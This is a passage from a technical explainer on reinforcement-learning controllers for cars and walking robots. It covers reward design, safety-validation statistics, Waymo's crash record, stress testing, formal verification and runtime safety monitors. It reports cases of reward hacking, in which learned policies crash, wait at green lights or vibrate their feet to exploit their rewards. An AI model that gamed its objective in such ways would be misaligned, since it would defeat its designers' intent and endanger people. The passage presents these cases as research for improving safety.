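The most careful Tartu driver gets 0 for staying parked, 2 for reaching all eight waypoints, and 1 − 2 = −1 for crashing halfway at 10 metres per second. Driving and parking therefore score the same on average when the chance of finishing the trip is p = 1/3, which works out to one crash per trip length. The waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a trip is roughly 400 metres. The reward passes the first test, since parking scores higher than a certain crash, but driving scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes every 500 metres.

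Even the strictest of the nine rewards in the survey would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Such low penalties are understandable. If a successful 10 km trip earns 1 point, the crash penalty would have to be about 83,000 points to require a policy to match the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. A policy crashes constantly early in training, so with a penalty that large it could quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value during training.

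Their other checks are for less obvious faults. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as its results. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Rewards can also leave out something important, such as passenger comfort, or count the same damage twice. All eight research teams that explained their reward design said they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove well. This catches the worst loopholes, but the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and amount of training the team used.

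A reward can fail these checks and still produce a policy that seldom crashes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave cars 1 point for reaching their goal, subtracted 0.75 for a collision, and let them drive on afterward. A car that crashed once and then arrived still earned 0.25, more than a parked car. Yet in 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their goal and only 0.44% collided, since a car could earn more by arriving without a crash. The checks are most informative about situations where safety and progress conflict, and a short simulated scene may not contain any.

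### Repairs, and what goes wrong with them

#### Simpler rewards

One response is to reward only the result. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that cars trained with a widely used driving reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The reward gave points at every step for driving at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. A car that waited through the short green phase could collect easy points throughout the next red one.

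Their replacement gives points only for completing the route, 100 in total, so waiting earns nothing. Smaller faults such as speeding reduce the points earned at that moment, and a collision ends the run and deducts 1 more point. With ordinary training settings, this reward worked worse than the old one, scoring 21 against 34 on a CARLA benchmark. When the algorithm used four times as much data for each adjustment, the new reward scored 38 and the old one only 2. With 30 times more training data, the new reward reached 64.

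But under the published formula, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns none. The new reward removes the loophole at green lights but still fails Knox's first test.

#### Constraints

Engineers can also set limits that the policy must respect, instead of penalizing every fault in the reward. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) describes walking policies trained this way for several legged robots, with only one reward weight left to tune. The policies worked on real robots. Morgenstein advises the opposite in *Deployment Ready RL*, saying that hard constraints hurt training and engineers should use penalties instead. Constraints can be easier to understand than reward weights, because a limit on joint torque has a physical meaning and a weight of 0.00002 doesn't. But constraints depend on the same measurements as rewards, so a strict ban on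 touching the red stop line in Tartu would still have allowed cars to drive around it.

#### Learning the reward from people

A third option is to show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and train a network to predict their answers. In the standard model, the probability that someone prefers run A to run B is

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

so a run that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. This avoids writing the reward by hand, but policies can exploit a learned reward too. Pan and colleagues cite a policy for the video game Pong that learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned reward for driving without already knowing what the right reward is.

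Collecting enough comparisons is also expensive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore keeps the handwritten reward and learns only a correction to it. The method compares runs of the current policy with runs of a second, often mediocre policy, and mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people reject. On four tasks, including a version of Pan's motorway ramp, it matched or beat every alternative by the end and usually needed fewer comparisons. On the traffic task, though, its early results were no better than those of a reward learned from scratch. On an insulin-dosing task, the repaired reward began to produce worse results with longer training. The preferences also came from a computer that knew the true reward, with some random errors added. Real people may be less consistent, and *Towards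 Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that preferences which don't reflect what a person really believes can mislead designers.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the machine accounts for several goals that would fit that evidence and acts cautiously.

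The Tartu team hasn't found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way properly, so it is considering using human driving data for rules that are hard to score.

### Why walking robots shake, and why engineers notice

A reward based only on whether a robot moves at the right speed leaves out how it should move. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated Unitree A1 with such a reward in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. The robot followed speed commands very accurately by vibrating its feet against the ground. This motion exploited errors in the simulated physics and was too violent to try on a real robot.

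They compared this policy with two others. One was trained with a handwritten reward that had 13 extra terms, most of them penalties for unwanted movement. The other learned its style from 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German shepherd. A second network learned to distinguish the dog's movements from the robot's, and the robot earned more reward when its movements looked more like the dog's. The table shows the results in simulation. The cost of transport is the mechanical power used, divided by weight and speed.

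| Reward | Speed when told to go 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and turning only | 1.61 m/s | 5.18 | 14.03 |
| With 13 handwritten terms | 1.67 m/s | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| With style learned from a dog | 1.52 m/s | 1.12 | 1.07 |

The shaking policy was the best of the three when judged only by speed. The dog-like policy used the least energy but was slightly slow. It also worked on the real robot, though Morgenstein warns that this kind of style reward can be hard to train and interpret.

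Penalties can cause odd behaviour as well. Morgenstein describes humanoids that take many small, nervous-looking steps, and suggests that a large penalty for falling may be the reason. If the penalties add up to more than the rewards, a robot can learn to fall over to end the attempt, much as the simulated cars in the Interstate 24 project learned to crash. Morgenstein's solution is to add a constant bonus for staying upright. However, each added term makes the reward more complicated, and *PALo* (2025) warns that complicated rewards can create new loopholes and unnatural movement.

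An ugly gait isn't always caused by the reward. Morgenstein also attributes unsteady humanoids to poor measurement of the robot. Menlo's *Reinforcement Learning Reward Design* reports that changing the reward didn't make the company's walking policy ready for hardware. Getting it ready took better models of the motors, delays and sensor readings.

Engineers usually catch these walking faults before release because walking is repetitive and the faults are easy to see. A robot that shakes or drags a leg does so within seconds in simulation, and the problem also shows in its torques and energy use. By contrast, the Tartu policy's shortcut appeared only at a red light with room in the oncoming lane, and the team found it by reviewing violations that CARLA had flagged under its own rules. Some walking faults also need deliberate tests. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid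 Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) built repeatable tests for the Digit humanoid that measure how well it follows commands, recovers from disturbances and saves energy. The tests revealed weaknesses that the researchers could then address by improving the policy.

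## How can a learned controller be shown to be safe enough before release?

The Tartu policy ran red lights often enough for its developers to notice. A product close to release should fail far less often, so its developer may see no dangerous failures during testing. The strength of this evidence for safety depends mainly on how long the test lasted.

### How long is a long enough test?

Suppose a machine fails at an average rate of r per mile and each mile carries the same risk. The chance of covering n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. To rule out a failure rate of r or more with 95% confidence, the test has to be so long that a machine with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

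e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

The same formula works for hours.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At least 500 hours between falls | 1,500 hours of walking |
| At most one dangerous event per million hours | 3 million hours |

The first row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, and uses the US death rate for 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. The other two rows show how much the testing time for a legged robot depends on which failure is counted. A test fleet that walks 2,000 hours a week could support the claim about falls in less than a week, but would need 1,500 weeks, or about 29 years, to support the claim about dangerous events.

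These are minimum figures. If the machine fails once during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and after two failures it becomes 6.3. The test must also resemble the intended use, because 1,500 hours on dry office floors is weak evidence of safety on icy ramps.

It takes even more driving to show that a car is better than human drivers. If H is the human failure rate and the car's true rate is c, Kalra and Paddock need about

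n = c × (2.49 / (H − c))²

miles. The constant 2.49 gives 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. Since the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are very expensive to prove. For deaths, an improvement of 20% would take 11 billion miles and one of 5% would take 215 billion. Injuries are more common, so a 20% improvement there would take 161 million miles.

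### Does old evidence count after retraining?

The formula assumes that the policy stays the same. Retraining can change numbers throughout a neural network, so an update that repairs one fault may alter the policy's behaviour in unrelated situations. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates.

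If a company drove 270 million miles without a death and treated them all as one test, it could rule out a rate above about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If it had split those miles equally among ten software versions and counted just the latest version's miles, it could only rule out rates above 11.

Waymo pools the miles driven by different software versions. It argues that safety researchers commonly do this, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next software version because it assumes that the update adds no serious new fault. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calls this kind of assumption "wildly favorable".

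Successive versions of a controller usually share sensors, training data and much of their code, so discarding all the test miles driven by earlier versions seems too strict. But a developer who wants to reuse those miles as evidence needs some test of what has changed.

### How Boston Dynamics tests a new Spot policy

Boston Dynamics runs the same kinds of tests on every change to Spot's software, including changes to its learned policy. It starts with many parallel simulations that become steadily harder. For example, engineers reduce floor friction to find the most slippery surface the robot can cross reliably. The new policy must improve on particular weaknesses and do no worse in hundreds of situations that the existing software already handles well.

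The policy then runs on an internal fleet of Spot robots. They operate day and night, indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floors and in simulated weather, for a total of more than 2,000 hours a week. If engineers can reproduce a fall in simulation, they add it to the training situations or to the tests. The company released its first learned policy after running it for thousands of hours in simulation and on real robots.

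This process is better at finding common faults than at measuring small improvements. Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 96 failures to estimate a failure rate to within 20%. If Spot fell once every 500 hours, collecting 96 falls would take 48,000 hours, or 24 weeks of the whole fleet's time.

Falls that engineers can't reproduce in simulation may be the most informative, because they could come from something the simulator lacks. Once engineers add a situation to the training, it can no longer serve as an independent test, since the policy has practised it.

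Counting falls also measures only part of the danger, since a robot that rarely falls could still walk into somebody. The published account of Spot's tests covers falls and mobility, so it doesn't show how often the robot might injure a person.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, enough to give useful evidence about injuries. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

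| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

#### How the comparison works

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of total traffic in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the places where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

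Waymo also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, so the adjustment explains only a small part of the result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

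This is a valuable check on Waymo's analysis, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The researchers couldn't do the same for other companies because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers a much wider area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's cars did better than people by either method, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on which streets the comparison includes.

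#### Who hits whom

The advantage also varies with the type of crash. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end crashes were only 48% less common. A Waymo car can do less to prevent a rear-end crash when the driver behind makes the mistake.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers, who relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, thought Waymo's mistakes usually involved too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

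*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among reported crashes, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. This lets it include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

#### What the critics say

Waymo's injury figures are probably somewhat lower because its cars often drive without passengers who could be hurt. Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

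Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the human data solves only part of this problem. In the IIHS study, which also excluded freeways, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Liu also wants independent experiments that control for weather and road conditions.

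The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for asking whether Waymo improves on today's traffic, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a modern car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. This suggests that old cars don't explain Waymo's advantage, but the comparison didn't separate careful drivers from the rest.

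The comparison can also miss harm that Waymo's cars cause without touching anyone. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which its car makes no contact, because police data normally leave out vehicles that make no contact. It also excludes freeways.

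None of these objections seems large enough to explain a reduction of around 80% in injury crashes. But the record reflects the whole system rather than RL alone, including remote staff who can advise a car in difficulty. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims should include details of this human help.

#### Why deaths are still an open question

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, though Zipper notes that Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley divides the miles by the deaths and gets a higher death rate than that of average American drivers, who drive about 80 million miles per death.

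At that human rate, 127 million miles would produce an expected 1.6 deaths, and two or more would occur by chance about 47% of the time. The comparison is also unfavourable to Waymo because it counts any fatal crash that includes a Waymo, while the national figure spreads each death over the miles of all the vehicles on the road. Teoh and colleagues' human data instead count vehicles in fatal crashes, with 4,895 over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, 2.8 vehicles would be expected to be in fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's two fatal crashes are therefore slightly above the first expected figure and slightly below the second, and neither difference is statistically significant.

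At least one more person has died since. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. We may learn nothing about Waymo's driving from such a crash, but excluding it would require judging fault, which Waymo's method avoids.

Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the cars added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace they would reach 2 billion in eight to nine years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

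### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Most miles contain nothing dangerous, so a developer can save a lot of testing time by concentrating on the dangerous moments. Two methods use RL to do this. They keep the driving software fixed and train a second policy to control the world around the vehicle.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. The testing policy controls disturbances such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. In a simple version, a run that ends in a failure earns

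log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one disturbance. A run without a failure gets a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest reward goes to the most likely sequence that causes a crash.

For example, suppose a car hits a pedestrian if the pedestrian hesitates, which happens one time in 10, and the sensors then misjudge the pedestrian's position, which happens one time in 100. This combination has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search selects it over a crash that requires a 1 in 10,000 event, such as the pedestrian suddenly sprinting. The method gives engineers a specific failure to examine, but doesn't by itself estimate how often the car will crash.

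*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues, including Liu, does estimate a rate. Its simulated drivers learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The method then corrects for having made those manoeuvres too common, using the weight

probability in real traffic / probability in the test

Suppose a driver ahead brakes suddenly in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. Each test crash that follows sudden braking counts as 0.001 of a real crash. If 1,000 test encounters produce 20 such crashes, the estimated real rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash per 50,000 encounters. Observing 96 crashes takes about 4,800 test encounters instead of 4.8 million ordinary ones.

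The testing policy is hard to train because crashes are also rare in its training. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments irrelevant to safety and joined the critical ones together, much as Gigaflow discards ordinary driving. They tested a real car on tracks with simulated traffic around it. Their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

This speed-up makes it practical to estimate crash rates that are too low to measure by waiting for crashes. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed probabilities. If sudden braking is really three times as common as assumed, the true crash rate in this example is three times as high as estimated. A hazard missing from the traffic model never appears in the test, however long the test runs.

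*TeraSim* (2025) also estimates crash rates, using simulated traffic that behaves naturally. It tested the planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, even though it received perfect information about the surrounding traffic. This result is enough to show that the planner needs work, but showing that the figure itself is accurate would require comparing it with crashes on real roads.

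### When does a simulated test count as evidence?

When a controller fails in simulation, engineers can judge whether the same failure could happen on a road, and they may be able to reproduce it on a track. A success is harder to check, because the simulator may have left out something that would have caused a crash.

Simulators can now generate both camera images and lidar data for a driving scene. The Waymo World Model does this using an adapted version of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or make the car take a different route from the one it originally drove, and they have simulated events such as a tornado, a flooded street and an encounter with an elephant.

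These simulated scenes can expose faults that would take decades of ordinary driving to find. However, Waymo gives no measured realism score for the model, and there are few lidar recordings of events such as tornadoes to compare with its output. Rarer events would be more useful to simulate, but there is less real data to check those simulations against.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, measures realism with paired tests. It recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same driving software in both and compares the behaviour. In 2025 the company reported a realism score of 99.7%. Comparing behaviour makes sense because how realistic an image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how the truck will respond to it. But the score isn't the probability that a simulated safety result is correct, since an average over many drives can stay very high even if the simulator is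 badly wrong about the few moments that lead to crashes.

Paired tests can also correct a simulated result. The basic estimate is

average of many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. Engineers repeat 50 of those runs on hardware, and the robot succeeds in 44 of them, compared with 45 in simulation. The success rate on hardware is 2 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 88%. If the real and simulated results differ in only one of the 50 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 from the real runs alone. If they differ in five pairs, this advantage almost disappears because the simulator predicts the results of individual runs poorly.

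In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues used this approach to evaluate policies for robot arms. They needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to reach a similar level of certainty. That is useful to a laboratory, but far smaller than the thousandfold reduction needed to test for rare failures.

By the rule of three, if 50 pairs of simulated and real runs all agree, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 6% of cases. Without further assumptions, a developer would need about 3 million real runs for comparison to show that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than one in a million runs. Simulation can reduce real testing, but developers still have to assume something about events that nobody has observed.

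### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers only the situations that engineers try. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range.

Many networks consist of units that calculate a sum and replace any negative result with zero. If a unit outputs the larger of 0 and 2x − y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 and 2. A verifier can pass such ranges through the network, layer by layer. But the ranges soon become too wide, because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on one another and so includes combinations that can't occur. The verifier can narrow the ranges by treating each unit's on and off states as separate cases, but each unit doubles the possible number of cases.

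*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, applied a more efficient version of this idea to an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, made up of 45 networks with 300 such units each. Checking every on-off pattern in one network could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Reluplex rules out most patterns without examining them individually. For example, it proved limits on the network's scores for different manoeuvres when another aircraft is far away and much slower, though some of its proofs took hours.

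Later tools can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but usually for much narrower claims, such as that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. The difficulty depends on the range of inputs and the network's structure as well as the number of parameters, so there is no sharp size limit. Digit's motor cortex and Gigaflow's policy are no larger than those image networks, so size alone might not rule out a narrow proof about either. A proof covering everything a driving model with 10 billion parameters might see is well beyond current methods.

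Safety can be hard to prove even for a small network. A verifier can't check that a car brakes for every pedestrian, because nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels contain one. To prove that a robot won't fall, the verifier has to follow the network and the robot's motion together over many steps, and the ranges of possible states it tracks widen at each step. It also needs equations for the motors and the ground, and if those are wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot.

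Verification is most useful for small components with a clear specification. Proving that a joint command never exceeds a limit is much easier than proving that the robot walks safely.

### Putting the evidence together

No single method is sufficient, so developers increasingly combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide a broad claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and state the assumptions that connect them.

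A warehouse robot might be required to fall on a person no more than once in a million hours. Testing this directly would take 3 million hours. The developer might instead show that the robot falls at most once every 500 hours, and that somebody is within reach in at most one of every 2,000 falls. If both claims hold, the robot falls on a person at most once in 500 × 2,000 hours, or one million hours. Showing the first claim would take 1,500 hours of walking without a fall. Evidence for the second could come from barriers, records of where people walk, and tests of a runtime monitor that stops the robot when somebody approaches.

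Combining these claims assumes that the robot is no more likely to fall when people are nearby. If it falls mainly when somebody bumps into it, people will be nearby in most falls, and the real rate could be close to one in 500 hours. Observing where people usually stand wouldn't reveal this. A good safety case states the assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider, including problems with machine learning, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. A developer can therefore follow the standard with a weak safety target unless the assessor or a regulator objects.

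Waymo decides whether a new version is ready for driverless operation using a safety case, whose overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and tests each candidate version against them. A separate review examines whether this process is adequate. Waymo uses its crash record as a later check on the process, not as the reason for releasing a particular version.

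UL 4600 similarly calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions after release. For the warehouse robot, that would mean recording who was nearby each time it fell. If people were within reach in 5 of the first 20 falls, the developer would have to withdraw the claim of one in 2,000, even if nobody had been hurt.

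## What protects people when a learned controller is wrong?

Even a well-tested policy will sometimes handle a situation badly, so engineers add software and hardware that can overrule it or stop the machine. These protections have to act early enough to work, and stopping is difficult for a robot that balances on two legs.

### The Simplex design

A common design, called Simplex, has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, one fast but unproven and the other slow but provably correct. A small extra program prevents the fast one from changing the items and checks that its result is sorted. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does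 the sorting, so the final list is always correct.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is the best one. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the machine in a state the trusted controller can still handle. The Boeing 777 airliner works this way. Its complex normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the range where a simpler controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, could keep it stable.

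The switch must therefore happen while the trusted controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A car 5 metres from a wall at 50 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable.

At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, a car needs

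vt + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at about 28 metres.

Switching to a trusted controller much earlier is safe but wastes the learned controller's abilities. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduced this waste by giving a wheeled robot several trusted controllers. They calculated in advance where each could recover under different conditions, so the monitor only had to look up the answer. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The system kept the robot safe when they introduced faults, and it also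 protected a real robot driven by an imitation-trained policy.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that does more of its computing during the drive. It calculates everywhere the car could be in the next few moments and switches away from the learned controller if that area touches an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach. This method fits the current situation more closely but takes more computing.

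The monitor also has to keep running if the learned controller's computer freezes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the neural network and the safety software in isolated parts of the same chip. The trusted controller can then take over if the network's output is late or dangerous. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

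### Barrier functions and shields

A safety filter corrects the policy's commands instead of replacing the policy. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For the braking car, it could be

h = distance to the obstacle − stopping distance

The filter lets h shrink only at a limited rate, for example by no more than h metres per second. At 15 metres per second, a car with 15 metres to spare may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 6 metres to spare it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and with none to spare it must brake at 5 m/s² or harder. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the policy's own command.

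A *shield* replaces a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones. One version, model predictive shielding, predicts where the policy's next action would lead and allows the action only if a backup controller could recover from there.

According to Jäger and colleagues, barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated machines, and the calculation may have no solution if the limits conflict. They add that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

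The filter's main weakness, which Simplex shares, is that it depends on a correct model and correct perception. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², so it needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road doesn't intervene until the obstacle is 26.25 metres away, and the car hits it at about 38 km/h. If the perception software misses the obstacle, h stays large and the filter does nothing.

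### Real-DRL: learning on hardware under a safety teacher

With *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) tried to make the trusted controller less dependent on a fixed model. In their system, an RL policy called the student keeps learning on the real robot. The teacher is a physics-based controller, unlike the learned teachers described earlier.

Suppose the robot must not tilt by more than 20 degrees. The teacher might take over at 12 degrees, which leaves a margin for delays. It updates its model from the latest sensor readings, steers the robot towards a smaller tilt, such as 6 degrees, and returns control to the student once the tilt is back below 12 degrees. The student also trains on recordings of these takeovers, which make up a larger share of the training data the closer the robot is to its limits.

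Mao and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, then had it learn to walk at 0.35 metres per second on a real four-legged robot. After five minutes of learning on the robot, split into 20 attempts of 15 seconds, they switched off the teacher and the student walked safely by itself. A comparison policy trained with random delays and friction did not stay within the safety limits on the real robot. With the teacher active, the robot also withstood kicks, pushes and a load of nearly 2 kg dropped on its back. The team showed these results on video but gave no success rates.

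The mathematical guarantee holds only if the error in the teacher's model stays below a known limit. Mao and colleagues accept that the error may exceed that limit, for example in a sudden snow squall, so they added a mechanism that estimates the error and compensates for it. The system still depends on a correct model, though less than a fixed backup does. In the walking experiment, "safe" referred to the robot's own motion, such as its height and speed, so the results don't show that it would avoid a person.

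### Waymo's validation layer and the end-to-end dispute

According to Waymo, a separate validation layer in its cars checks each proposed path against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. To make these checks possible, Waymo's models produce explicit descriptions of objects and the road in addition to the internal signals that neural networks normally exchange.

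This resembles Simplex, but the checker isn't a simple, proven component. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as RL. A learned checker may recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also be wrong.

Waymo's validation layer could be wrong at the same moment as the driving model. In an earlier description by Waymo, the part of the model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating that path. If that part overlooks a pedestrian, the validation layer could overlook the same pedestrian unless it has another source of information. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't explain which inputs it shares with the driving model, how often it intervenes or how often it approves a bad path.

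Waymo considers such a layer essential for driverless operation. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He says that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a mistake by reloading. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that take the end-to-end approach. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of driverless testing.

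Wayve replies that preset rules fail in the unusual situations where they are needed most. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something unexpected happens. Chief executive Alex Kendall argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combining rules with a learned system can produce "the worst of both worlds". For example, a rule against crossing a solid line could trap a car behind a fallen tree.

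The two companies' approaches overlap. Kendall also says that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that the architecture itself has to be safe. Wayve's system produces a safety map and identifies safe paths, while Waymo's checker is partly learned. They disagree mainly about whether the check should be separate from the driving model. The best evidence would be a comparison of the same car with and without a separate check, but neither company offers such a comparison. Waymo's crash record can't show whether a separate check is better because it reflects the whole system.

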